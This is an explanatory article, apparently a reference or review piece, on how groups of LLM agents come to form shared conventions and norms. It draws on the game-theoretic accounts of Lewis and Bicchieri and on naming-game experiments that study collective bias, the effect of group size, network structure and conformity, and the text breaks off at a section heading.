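# How Groups of AI Agents Form, Test and Keep Shared Norms

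## What conventions and norms are

Conventions and social norms are informal rules that members of a group use to coordinate their behavior. A convention is one of several arrangements that would all have worked, such as which side of the road to drive on. A social norm holds people to behavior that puts them at some disadvantage, such as waiting their turn. Philosophers and economists have long studied how human groups develop such rules without anyone designing them. Researchers now study the same process in groups of LLM agents, which are programs that use a large language model (a system trained on very large amounts of text) to choose their actions or messages.

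Much of the vocabulary comes from game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Take two software agents in one company. Every night the first exports the day's orders to a file, and the second imports that file into the accounts. JSON and CSV, two common ways of laying out data as text, would serve equally well. But an importer set up for one cannot read the other, and each agent must pick before it sees the other's choice. Score a match as 1 for each agent and a mismatch as 0, with the exporter's payoff first in each cell:

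| | Importer picks JSON | Importer picks CSV |
|---|---|---|
| **Exporter picks JSON** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Exporter picks CSV** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a coordination game, in which each party does best by matching the other and there is more than one way to match. "Both JSON" is an equilibrium, meaning that neither party gains by switching alone. "Both CSV" is also an equilibrium, and nothing in the table favours one over the other.

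The exporter's best choice therefore depends on what it expects the importer to do. Let *p* be the probability the exporter assigns to the importer picking JSON. Picking JSON is then worth *p* and picking CSV is worth 1 − *p*, so JSON is the better choice when *p* is above one half. Suppose instead that feeding a JSON file to a CSV importer corrupts the accounts and gives both agents a payoff of −8. JSON is now worth *p* − 8(1 − *p*), and it beats CSV only when *p* is above 0.9. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), worked through games like this and measured how hard an equilibrium is to reach by the confidence it requires.

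The parties' interests do not have to align exactly. If JSON were slightly easier for the exporter and CSV slightly easier for the importer, they would prefer different formats, but each would still rather match on the other's preferred format than fail to match.

### When agreement is not enough

Suppose the agents have settled on a format and now send each other files. Each can clean its file before sending it by removing duplicates and repairing dates. Cleaning lowers the sender's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 3. An agent that neither cleans nor receives a clean file gets a payoff of 1.

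| | Importer cleans | Importer skips |
|---|---|---|
| **Exporter cleans** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Exporter skips** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers come from the Prisoner's Dilemma in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). An agent gets 1 more by skipping than by cleaning, whatever the other agent does. So both skip and get 1 each, when they could have got 3 each by both cleaning. A social dilemma is a situation like this, in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate.

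The two games differ in what happens when the agents can talk beforehand. In the format game, the exporter only has to announce JSON and the importer to believe it. The agreement doesn't need to be binding because, as Lewis observed, each party then does best by acting as it has led the other to expect. In the cleaning game, an importer that believes the exporter's promise to clean gets 3 by cleaning and 4 by skipping, so believing in the agreement gives it a reason to break it.

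Either the payoffs or what the parties want has to change. A sanction, meaning any penalty imposed on a party for its conduct, can bring about this change, and so can the prospect of meeting again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reports the economist Robert Sugden's argument that people who play such a game indefinitely may come to cooperate for as long as the other side does.

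### Lewis on conventions

Words seem to get their meanings by convention, yet the first speakers cannot have agreed on those meanings, because they would have needed a language to do so. Lewis answered this puzzle by arguing that agreement is only one way to produce the expectations that solve a coordination problem. People also converge on whatever stands out. In experiments by the economist Thomas Schelling, subjects who could not communicate matched their choices much more often than they would have by chance.

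People also follow precedent. If JSON worked last night, each agent has some reason to expect JSON tonight. Precedent helps only if both agents interpret it the same way, and they may not. For example, Ann phones Bob, the line drops, and Ann calls back. The next day Bob phones Ann and the line drops again. "Ann calls back" and "whoever phoned first calls back" both fit what happened the day before, but under the first rule Ann should call and under the second Bob should.

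The definition that came out of this, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives it, covers a regularity in how the members of a population behave in some recurring situation. The regularity is a convention if and only if the following hold, and are common knowledge in the population:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions.
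4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, on condition that at least all but one do.
5. There is some alternative regularity, incompatible with this one, to which everyone would prefer general conformity on condition that at least all but one conformed to it.

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fifth condition makes a convention arbitrary, since an alternative such as CSV would also have worked. Lewis later relaxed the definition to allow occasional exceptions.

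Critics have disputed nearly every clause of the definition. Ken Binmore and Richard Moore reject the common-knowledge requirement. Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people whose religion holds that their language is the only possible one. They know of no alternative, yet it seems odd to deny that their language is conventional. Bicchieri requires much less. On her account, a convention needs a coordination game in which each party does strictly worse by departing from the pattern, and enough people who expect enough others to follow it. She argues that ordinary expectations about what others will do are enough to sustain an existing convention. Her version seems more usable for software, because an experimenter can change what an agent has seen of its partners and observe the effect, whereas endless levels of mutual knowledge would be hard to test even in people.

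### Bicchieri on social norms

For social dilemmas and other games that mix conflict with a possible joint gain, Bicchieri adds a further kind of expectation. A rule is a social norm in a population if a large enough part of it consists of people who know that the rule exists and applies to the situation at hand, and who prefer to follow it on two conditions:

- They believe that enough others follow it (empirical expectations).
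- They believe that enough others expect them to follow it, in the sense of thinking that they ought to (normative expectations). Some people need to believe in addition that those others would like them to conform and may punish or reward them.

The preference is conditional, which is central to her account. Someone who would clean files regardless of what others did or thought has a personal rule, perhaps a moral one. A norm follower ranks the outcomes of the cleaning game in a new order, from best to worst: both clean, both skip, skip while the other cleans, clean while the other skips. This makes "both clean" an equilibrium alongside "both skip", so the norm turns the dilemma into a coordination game for those who hold it.

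The follower still has to guess whether the partner will clean. Suppose the four outcomes, from best to worst, are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to the follower (Bicchieri gives only the order), and the partner cleans with probability *p*. Cleaning is then worth 3*p* on average and skipping 2 − *p*, so the follower cleans when *p* is above one half. Other values in the same order could change the threshold, but there would still be one. After meeting a defector, the follower lowers *p* and may go back to skipping. Bicchieri sees this in laboratory experiments with repeated dilemmas, where cooperation starts high and falls steeply once some players defect.

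A convention exists only while people follow it, but on Bicchieri's account a social norm can exist even when nobody does. Her example is the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers whom Turnbull described in 1972. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. They worked at night because of a norm of reciprocity, but an observer who counted returned favours would have missed it.

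The beliefs that sustain a norm may also be false. For example, each woman in a community may privately dislike wearing the veil, but see all the others wearing it and conclude that they do so from conviction and expect the same of her. *Mathematical frameworks for the analysis of norms* (Sontuoso, 2024) treats Bicchieri's account as the common understanding across several modelling traditions, but its game-theoretic definition requires the parties to be right about what others approve of. Read strictly, that definition would exclude the veil case. A looser reading that allows false beliefs seems preferable for studying agents, because it leaves open whether a group's members approve of what they all do.

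### Driving, queueing, copies and protocols

Driving on one side of the road is the textbook example of a convention. In Lewis's account, each driver keeps to the side that most others use. Bicchieri adds that a driver who ignores the rule endangers other people, so they want everyone to follow it and blame anyone who does not. This makes the convention a social norm as well, and it is usually also a law.

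Queueing is different because someone who cuts in while everybody else stands in line gets served sooner. The orderly queue is therefore not an equilibrium of the bare game, and Lewis's fourth condition fails for anyone who would rather be the exception. But if everyone pushes in, everyone is worse off. This is the cleaning game with more players, and Bicchieri's conditions fit it, since people wait if others wait and if they believe that others think they should. Programs that share a busy server have the same problem when one of them retries immediately and the rest hold back. The *form* of the queue, such as a line or numbered tickets, is a convention within the norm.

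At each step, an LLM agent's program assembles a text with the agent's instructions, some record of what has happened and a request for the next move. The model produces a reply, the program carries it out as a message or a command, and the result goes into the record. That record is the agent's memory, and it may hold a full log of past rounds, a summary, or notes in a file. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, usually stay the same throughout, so anything the agent learns about its partners has to be in its memory. Training a model costs far more than starting another copy, so ten agents are often one model run with ten different memories.

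Suppose ten copies of a model all write JSON because their training left them with that habit. If each would write JSON whatever the others did, they have a shared habit rather than a convention, even though it looks like a convention from outside because everyone conforms, it works, and CSV would have worked as well. Bicchieri gives the human example of people in Pittsburgh, who wear coats in winter and expect one another to, but would go on wearing them if everyone else stopped. Lepore and Stone, in *David Lewis on Convention*, describe the requirement for a convention in terms of flexibility, since Lewis's conventions rest on the parties' knowledge that the others could act otherwise.

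Changing what one copy has reason to expect can show whether it uses JSON out of habit or because it expects the others to, which watching the ten copies agree cannot. For example, we could give it a memory in which its last several partners used CSV. If it keeps using JSON and the files fail, it was following a habit. If it switches, its choice was at least conditional on the others, though habit may also have contributed to its earlier use of JSON. The test does not depend on what goes on inside the model, because Bicchieri allows beliefs and preferences to be dispositions to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, without conscious deliberation. The two cases differ observably even if a program has no real expectations.

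Copies of the same model can have conventions with one another. *Convention for One* (2026), a short paper on human cases, argues that even a single person can have conventions between earlier and later selves. In its example, Kate wakes at night, takes a pill, and tips the bottle over so that she will know in the morning that she took it. Without the tipped bottle she would not know, which counters the philosopher Andrei Marmor's argument that one-person conventions are impossible because nobody is ignorant of their own past actions. A copy of a model that starts work without another copy's memory is similarly ignorant of what that copy did. If the copies come to mark finished files with a particular suffix, and each uses it because the others will read it that way, they have a convention in the full sense.

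The same paper counts many routines, such as brushing one's teeth before bed, as conventions with oneself, while Bicchieri uses tooth-brushing as her example of a mere habit. The claims are about different things. Bicchieri brushes her teeth whether or not other people do, so there is no convention between her and them, but when a person brushes may still be an arbitrary arrangement with their later self.

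Conventionality also comes in degrees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes work by Mandy Simons, Kevin Zollman and Cailin O'Connor in which a solution is less arbitrary the more likely it was to emerge. If every copy strongly favours JSON from the start, JSON was close to certain to become the shared format, and the outcome is only slightly conventional even if each copy's choice now depends on the others'.

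Last, a designer may impose the protocol. If the code permits only JSON, the agents have no choice and therefore no convention, although the designers may have one among themselves if they chose JSON because other firms use it. If the designer merely instructs the agents to use JSON, whether they have a convention depends on why they keep using it. An agent that would obey the instruction even with a partner that reads only CSV is following an order. If the agents would keep using JSON after the instruction was removed, because each expects the others to use it, they have a convention that the instruction merely started. Lewis was clear that a convention's origin does not matter, and that it can start by luck or by agreement.

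### What a group's agreement can settle

The format the agents use for the nightly file depends only on their own practice. If they all move to CSV, the format becomes CSV, and no further fact could show the whole group to be mistaken about it. But the number of orders in the file doesn't depend on what the agents agree on. If the file holds 412 orders and every agent agrees on 415, they are all wrong.

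Facts that rest on convention are still facts, and people can be wrong about them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives money and property as examples. Convention largely settles who owns a house, yet a newcomer can be plainly mistaken about it. Describing something in conventional words also doesn't make the thing itself conventional. Lewis noted that geological truths are stated in particular words by convention, but the rocks don't exist because of that convention.

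Many practical questions depend on both convention and fact. Whether the file contains errors depends on what the agents have agreed to count as an error and on what is in the file. They are free to accept blank dates, but if they agree to count them as errors, they cannot change by vote whether the file contains any. The boundary between convention and fact can also move. Physicists originally defined kinetic energy as ½*mv*², but Einstein's mechanics later made that formula false. Hilary Putnam used this example to argue against any permanent division between statements true by convention and other statements.

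## How a shared convention forms from paired interactions

The exporter and the importer deal only with each other, so after one match on JSON, both know what to pick the next night. In a larger group whose members meet in random pairs, one match is a much less reliable guide to what the next partner will pick. Two agents may agree on JSON while another two agree on CSV, and if they swap partners the next night, the new pairs may not match. The naming game is the standard model of how such a group can arrive at one convention.

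Luc Steels published an early version in 1995, in which artificial agents built up a shared spatial vocabulary. Andrea Baronchelli, Steels and colleagues cut it down to a minimal form in 2006. Each agent keeps a list of names for one object, and all the lists start empty. The game then repeats these steps:

1. Two agents meet at random, one as speaker and one as hearer.
2. The speaker picks a name at random from its list, or invents one if the list is empty.
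3. If the hearer's list contains that name, the meeting succeeds, and both agents delete every other name from their lists.
4. If it doesn't, the meeting fails, and the hearer adds the name to its list.

At first most meetings fail and the lists grow. But a name that happens to be on more lists than the others succeeds more often, and each success deletes the other names from both agents' lists. A small accidental lead therefore grows until only one name is left. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, because the rules treat all names alike but the group still settles on one.

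In the 1990s Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz studied the same problem with a different rule, in which agents add up the recent payoffs from each action and switch to the action with the higher total. *Graph Feedback Controls Consensus and Clique Formation in Open-Weight Language-Model Populations* (Saab and Abdallah, 2026) places that work in a long line of research in which repeated local encounters select one of several equally good equilibria. In 2015 Damon Centola and Baronchelli ran the naming game with people. Participants could not see the whole group, but they settled on shared names through paired encounters alone.

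### Groups of language-model agents

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had LLM agents play the game. Each group had 24 agents, all running the same model, and a pool of 10 letters to use as names. At each step the program drew two agents at random and asked each for a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't.

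Each agent's prompt contained the rules, the ten letters in a freshly shuffled order, and the agent's last five interactions, including both players' choices and the points earned. It instructed the model to think step by step and gave each player the goal of maximizing its own points. The prompt described a game between two players and didn't mention a group. No points depended on how many agents agreed overall.

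The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Llama-3.1. With each model, groups of agents running the same model came to agree on a single letter. Early meetings mostly failed, and several letters were about equally common. Then one letter quickly took over. This happened by population round 15 for every model except Llama-2, the oldest of the four. (A population round is a unit of time that grows with the number of agents.) The average success rate rose much as it does in the minimal naming game. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement, as did groups choosing among 26 letters.

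### From an even first move to a favourite letter

Although the ten letters were equally good names, some won markedly more often than the expected one run in ten or so, and the favourites differed between models. The order of the list can't explain this because the program reshuffled it for every agent at every step.

Some of the skew existed before the agents interacted. Individual agents with empty memories overwhelmingly picked A when they could choose from the whole alphabet, and their groups settled on A. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 agents also favoured some letters in their first choices from the ten-letter pool, which excluded A. Llama-2 and Claude agents showed no detectable preference in that pool, but their groups still favoured particular letters.

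To find out where this preference came from, Ashery and colleagues cut the pool to Q and M and recorded how a Llama-3.1 agent responded to each short history. With an empty memory it picked M 50.8% of the time over 10,000 trials, which is compatible with a fair coin. After one meeting it followed a simple rule. It repeated its letter after a match (99.4% of the time) and switched to its partner's letter after a mismatch (97.3%). Averaged over the four possible histories, the probability of M was 0.487, which is still statistically even. (The published table gives one of the four values as 0.0951, but only 0.951 produces that average.)

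Agents start to treat the two letters differently at the third meeting. The eight most likely histories form four pairs, and the histories in each pair are identical except that Q and M are swapped. An agent that treated the letters alike would pick M in one history as often as it picked Q in the other, so its probabilities of picking M in the two histories would add up to 1.

| First two meetings | Probability of M if the agent began with Q | Probability of M if it began with M | Sum |
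|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatch, switch, mismatch | 0.549 | 0.848 | 1.397 |
| Mismatch, switch, match | 1.000 | 0.004 | 1.004 |
| Match, then mismatch | 0.936 | 0.159 | 1.095 |
| Two matches | 0.011 | 0.999 | 1.010 |

The eight probabilities average 0.563. Almost four fifths of the amount above 0.5 comes from the top row, where the agent has tried both letters and failed with both. An agent that began with M goes back to M 85% of the time, but one that began with Q goes back to Q only 45% of the time. Once agents favour M, their partners encounter it and succeed with it more often, so the preference grows until the whole group uses M.

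Ashery and colleagues conclude that a group can have a bias that its members don't have when tested alone, but this depends on the test. These agents are unbiased with an empty memory, yet giving a single agent the eight histories is enough to reveal the uneven responses in the table. The group supplies these histories. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) makes use of this by replacing live models with tables of how likely each model is to pick each word in each state of memory. Simulations with these tables closely reproduce the behaviour of live groups. Someone checking a model for such biases could therefore catch many of them without running a group, but only by testing more than the first move.

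### Did the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, doubt that conventions formed spontaneously in these groups. They object that the simulation's code limits an agent's options to the last name that matched, as the minimal naming game does, so the agent's picking that name again would be trivial. Their main objection is that the models were probably trained on research about coordination games, so the agents may simply reproduce what players in such games are known to do.

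To test this, Barrie and Törnberg gave 14 models the rules of the experiment, ten times each. They asked what theory the setup resembled, what to do after a match, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game and recommended repeating the successful choice. Many models, though fewer, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg add that people have a similar problem, since economics students reach equilibrium in coordination games more often than others.

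The objection about trimming seems the weaker one. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend trimming as a standard part of the game and point out that two agents who keep using their first shared name make agreement in the wider group harder. The recorded responses also count against the objection. An agent that matched on Q and then met a partner that chose M picked M 94% of the time, which a rule holding it to the last matched name would forbid. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) offered their agents all ten letters at every move, and the number of letters in use still fell quickly.

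To test whether the models were relying on training data, Flint Ashery and colleagues also asked them whether they were playing against one player or a whole population. Every model answered "one player" in all five trials. This suggests that the models were not drawing on naming game research, most of which is about large groups. The models' own advice also fails in a group. Different pairs succeed first with different letters, so if every agent kept using the first letter that succeeded, the group would never agree.

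The letters are also interchangeable, so nothing in the literature favors a particular one. When Llama-3.1 groups started out agreed on their weaker letter, they drifted to the stronger one without outside influence, although the standard advice would be to keep the letter they had agreed on. A minority of agents that always used another letter could also get a settled group to switch to it, which would not happen if the agents were following a fixed script.

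This is a good answer to the claim that the agents follow a remembered script for the whole group. It doesn't explain where the local rule of repeating after a match and copying after a mismatch comes from, and that rule may well come from training. The coordination would still be emergent by the paper's definition, which requires only that it arise across the group from local incentives without a central institution. Programmers write the rules of the minimal naming game by hand, after all. But the rule's origin matters to anyone who takes these groups as evidence about people.

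A simpler possibility is that copies of one model pick the same letter because of a shared tendency, without having formed a convention.

### Shuffled names and altered payoffs

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) helps to separate these explanations. It tested twelve open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) on five games with published human results. The naming game again had 24 agents, ten names and a memory of five interactions. A convention counted as formed when at least 95% of the last 50 interactions matched.

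Ten of the twelve models formed conventions. Six did so after 50 interactions, the earliest point at which the measure could detect one. Bin Tareaf kept full records for five of those six. In all five, the agents matched in each of the first twenty interactions, always on the first name in the list, so they agreed before they had any experience to learn from.

However, all the agents had seen the names in the same order, and the program filled in the first name whenever it couldn't read a reply. Bin Tareaf therefore gave each agent its own random order. The same five models then needed 75 to 129 interactions and still settled on the same name as before. Agents playing the minimal naming game needed a median of 2,076. So these models share a preference for a particular name, which explains much of why they agree so quickly, but they still need some interactions to agree when they don't see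 the names in the same order.

Ashery and colleagues shuffled the letters from the start and left out A, and most early meetings between their agents failed. The groups had real disagreement to resolve, so shared habit explains less of their result than of Bin Tareaf's.

Bin Tareaf also tested a version of the naming game that did not reward the textbook result. Agents earned points for picking *different* names, but they still converged on the same one. Bin Tareaf takes this as evidence that the finding is robust. I think it at least partly supports Barrie and Törnberg's explanation, or one based on habit, because agents guided by the payoffs should have avoided each other's names. The result is also not a convention in Lewis's or Bicchieri's sense, since each agent would do better by departing from it.

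The altered versions of the other games give mixed evidence. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma changed so that cooperating always gave the higher payoff, Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in 32% of final rounds. People often defect at the end of the ordinary game, but defecting had no benefit in this version.

Another test used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects. Bin Tareaf gave the responder 40 points for rejecting, so it should have rejected any lower offer. Only one of the twelve models, the only one trained for reasoning, set its cut-off correctly. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30, about where people usually stop rejecting, but accepted offers of 33 and 37, even though it would have earned more by rejecting them.

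These results support the general worry about training data, but they cast doubt on Barrie and Törnberg's way of detecting the problem. Whether a model could name a game when asked did not predict any of the behaviour that Bin Tareaf measured. Researchers therefore need to test the objection separately for each game, by observing what agents do when the familiar answer is no longer rewarded.

The models in this comparison were small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so the results may not carry over to larger ones. The results also depended on details that should not have mattered. Phi-3 formed conventions in 90% of runs when the agent's persona was written as a sentence, but in none when the same persona was formatted as a table. Llama-3.1-8B never formed one under the standard prompt but always did with a self-interested persona.

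### Fixed networks and the length of memory

In the experiments described so far, any agent could meet any other. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert instead placed 16 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash on fixed networks, where each could meet only its three neighbours. Four of the eight networks had short paths between agents and little clustering, while the other four had longer paths and often tight clusters. The agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions, and the study had 432 runs of 1,600 meetings each.

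Success between neighbours was a poor measure of agreement across the group. A network of this kind has 24 links. If two clusters use different letters and only two links join them, the other 22 links still connect agents that match, so the success rate is 92% even though the group has no common convention. The long-path networks ended with average success rates of 89 to 94%, but kept more letters in use than the short-path networks.

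Longer memory left more letters in use on both kinds of network, but it made runs settle sooner on one kind and later on the other. A run settles when the number of letters in use reaches its final value, which may be more than one.

| Memory | Short-path networks settled after | Long-path networks settled after |
|---|---|---|
| 2 interactions | 419 meetings | 926 meetings |
| 10 interactions | 615 meetings | 190 meetings |

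Mehdizadeh and Hilbert attribute this to what the extra memory contains. In a tight cluster, an agent meets the same few partners repeatedly, so a long memory soon fills with the cluster's own letter and the group stops changing early, with several letters still in use. On a short-path network, a long memory preserves meetings from before the neighbours changed their letters, and these old records make the agent slower to switch. Agents that linked different parts of a network did worst, because their partners pulled them towards different letters. Coordination was best on short-path networks with a memory of two interactions, where 99.6% of the final meetings succeeded.

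The study also compared two rules that might describe the agents' choices. In the first, an agent picks the letter its partners have used most often in the meetings it remembers. In the second, which is close to Shoham and Tennenholtz's rule, it picks the letter that has earned it the most on average. The partner-based rule fitted better at every memory length. This is some evidence that the agents were following expectations about others, as a convention requires, though simply copying partners would produce much the same choices. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, given 240 of the same histories, made the same choice as Gemini about 95% of the time. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not run whole groups of either model.

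Memory can also take different forms. In *From Signals to Structure*, Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) had two agents running GPT-5.4-mini invent a code for eight objects in a signalling game. One agent sent a string of symbols, and the other had to work out which object it meant. All the agents could see their last 20 interactions, and some also had a private notebook that they rewrote each round.

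With 25 possible messages, pairs with notebooks reached 87% accuracy, compared with 25% for guessing. Without notebooks, accuracy peaked at a moderate number of possible messages and declined with more. But agents that stored their code as a list of separate entries did worse than agents with no lasting record, because outdated and conflicting entries piled up.

### Who gets to meet whom

A program that runs many agents can also decide during the run which of them meet. Saab and Abdallah studied this with ten agents, ten made-up labels and 200 rounds, using small open-weight models. They first confirmed that the agents needed memory to reach agreement. When agents had no record of their partners' labels, none of 45 runs ended in agreement, even though any agent could meet any other. With 3 or 10 interactions in memory, every group reached agreement at least once.

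When agents were paired only if their preferences among the labels were already similar, groups that mixed four models ended in agreement in just 21 of 189 runs, and the agreement never held through the last 20 rounds. This was partly because agents in different cliques stopped meeting, and partly because some agents went more than a hundred rounds without meeting anyone.

Saab and Abdallah separated the two causes. When they kept the same agents active in each round but paired them at random, 31 of 189 runs ended in agreement. When they also spread the same number of meetings evenly over all ten agents, 78 did. When every agent had a partner in every round but that partner was always as similar as possible, none of the 27 runs ever reached agreement.

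Contact between cliques wasn't always enough to produce agreement either. Groups made up only of Yi, a 6-billion-parameter model, nearly always agreed. But in one group that mixed Yi with TinyLlama and two sizes of the Qwen model, Yi agents adopted a different label from another model in only 1.5 to 3% of cases, and the other models adopted Yi's labels almost as rarely. With three of the pairing methods, including random pairing, the group repeatedly ended with eight agents on one label and two on another. The evidence from single-model groups therefore leaves a serious gap, because agents built by different companies will often run different models.

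Groups of Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B agents reached agreement at some point in all 72 comparable runs per model, but the 14B groups later lost it in every run and the 32B groups in only three. Part of the reason may be that the smaller model gave too much weight to the latest meeting. When two records favoured one label and the most recent record favoured another, the 14B model preferred the most recent label 92% of the time and the 32B model 25%. That can't be the whole explanation, since both models' groups recovered when Saab and Abdallah inserted a single conflicting record into their memories.

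Every agent in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks had three neighbours. Where the number of neighbours varies, it may itself affect the outcome. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) told agents running one small Mistral model how many of the accounts they followed had shared a political post, then asked whether they would share it too. Agents shared it at most 1% of the time when 2 of 10 accounts had, but between 20 and 94% of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of 100 had. Forecasts of how far posts would spread went wrong when they ignored the number of contacts. Sharing a post isn't a coordination game, but forecasts of how a convention spreads could go wrong in the same way if agents have different numbers of neighbours.

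## How group size and copying the majority change the outcome

Most of the naming-game groups described so far had 24 agents or fewer, and the largest had 200. Bigger groups are expensive to run because each choice an agent makes takes a separate call to a language model. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, avoided this expense by replacing live agents with tables of a model's responses, as *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* does. Quadir, summarizing the 2026 study for City St George's, University of London, reports that group sizes ranged from two agents to a million.

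### Turning a model into a table

Each table stays small because the agents had only two words to choose from and remembered only their last five meetings. Each of the two players in a meeting picks one of two words, so a meeting can go four ways, and there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible memories of five meetings. The shorter memories from early in the game, including the empty one, bring the total to 1,365. With ten words, as in the experiment by Ashery and colleagues, the total would be about ten billion.

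A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a score and draws the next one according to those scores. Flint and colleagues put each of the 1,365 memories into the prompt, recorded the scores of the two permitted words at the point where the agent's word would come, and converted them into probabilities. The answer format put the word before the reason, so the model had to choose before writing any reasoning. A simulated agent looks up its current memory in the table of these probabilities and draws a word accordingly.

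In a preprint of the same title, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) checked part of such a table against ordinary replies. They gave Microsoft's Phi-4 model each of the 64 possible memories of three meetings and collected 1,000 replies to each. The replies differed from the table at the 5% significance level in four cases, when about three would be expected by chance alone. Simulated groups also settled on each word about as often as live groups did.

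### Three changes to individual bias

The main study tested Phi-4, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B (a Qwen model) and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. It used eleven pairs of words with social meaning, such as "man" and "woman", for which earlier research had found bias in language models. For each model and pair, Flint and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups of 24 agents. They compared how often a single agent with an empty memory picked a word and how often whole groups settled on it.

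Groups sometimes amplified a bias their members already had. GPT-4o and Llama agents leaned towards "Mexican" over "American" on their first move, and their groups settled on "Mexican" even more often. Interaction could also create a bias. Agents running either model were neutral between "White" and "African", but their groups favoured "African". In another case the group reversed the bias, as the agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay" but their groups favoured "gay".

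The minimal naming game reproduces only the first of these effects. If its agents have a fixed leaning towards one word, the group magnifies that leaning but doesn't create or reverse one. LLM agents differ because their leaning changes with what they remember, as it did with Q and M in the earlier experiment. "Neutral" again means only that agents with an empty memory are less than one percentage point from an even choice.

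The results depended heavily on the model. Agents of all four models started with nearly the same leaning between "her" and "his", but Qwen and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT and Llama groups settled on "his". GPT groups showed only mild collective bias overall, whereas for most word pairs Llama groups ended on the same word almost every time.

### How many agents it takes to fix the outcome

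The larger the group, the more predictable its choice. Flint and colleagues call the word that large groups settle on the strong word and the other one the weak word. For GPT-4o groups choosing between "White" and "African", the strong word was "African":

| Agents in the group | Runs that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

Above some size, every group that reaches agreement settles on the strong word. That size was two agents for Llama choosing between "short" and "tall", but about 10,000 for Qwen choosing between "Black" and "White". Group size can also change the direction of the bias. Llama's reversal from "straight" to "gay" appeared only in groups of six or more, so a test with five agents would not have shown it.

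Small groups are unpredictable because luck matters more in them. Among three agents, one or two early matches on the weak word can fill everyone's memory with it, and the group soon settles on that word. Among 1,000 agents, a few such matches hardly change which word the next agent is likely to meet, so the strong word's small, steady advantage has time to take effect.

Flint and colleagues make this precise with a mean-field argument, which replaces the individual agents with averages over an infinitely large group. The fraction of agents with each of the 1,365 memories fully describes such a group. These fractions and the table give the average rate at which agents move from one memory to another. In an infinite group, agents move at exactly these average rates, so chance plays no part. Since every agent starts with an empty memory, the group can follow only one path, and for most pairs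 that path ends with every agent using the strong word.

A group can end on the strong word for two reasons. Sometimes agreement on the weak word is unstable, so a few deviations from it grow until the group leaves it. In other cases agreement on either word is stable, and the group ends on the strong word because it started closer to that outcome, in what mathematicians call its basin of attraction. Flint and colleagues' preprint lists both outcomes as stable for all eleven pairs with GPT-4o and Phi-4. A large group of these agents that began in agreement on the weak word should therefore keep it through small disturbances, even though a group of the same size that started from nothing would end on the strong word.

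A large group doesn't guarantee agreement either. Large Llama groups often failed to agree on "less" or "more", because agreement on either word was unstable. They had similar trouble with "old" and "young".

### What "misalignment" means in this study

Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between what agents prefer on their own and what their group settles on. In AI safety, the word usually means that a system's behaviour departs from human values or intentions, but they state that their usage does not refer to misalignment with human values. For example, a group that uses "gay" as its arbitrary password is not expressing a view about anyone.

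The study's table came entirely from questions put to one model at a time. This contradicts the stronger lesson in the university's summary, where Quadir writes that "no amount of single-agent evaluation" will reveal the unwanted outcomes of groups. As with Q and M, single-agent tests fail when they stop at the first move. However, testing every history becomes much harder when agents are not limited to choosing between two words.

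The study also has limits that matter for real systems. All the agents in a group ran the same model, any agent could meet any other, and the biases are specific to this game. When Flint and colleagues had agents give short reasons for their choices, larger groups again had stronger biases, but whether reversal still occurs in that version is untested.

### When every agent sees the whole group

An agent in the naming game sees only its own recent meetings. In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) instead showed each agent what all the other agents had chosen. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 under a slightly longer title.

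The program picked one agent at a time and gave it a prompt listing all the other agents, under random names, with the option each one currently supported. The agent then chose which option to support. The options were the letters k and z, which the program swapped at random to cancel any preference for one letter. Agents had no memory and could not see their own current choice.

The agents also got no reward for matching, and the prompt didn't ask them to agree, so this was not a coordination game. Their agreement is closer to conformity, which means changing one's choice towards the majority's because it is the majority's. It is not a convention in Lewis's or Bicchieri's sense.

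Groups of 50 agents started evenly split, and each agent chose ten times on average. Groups running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 simulations, while groups running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. Llama 3 70B groups moved towards agreement but did not reach it in the time available.

### The majority force

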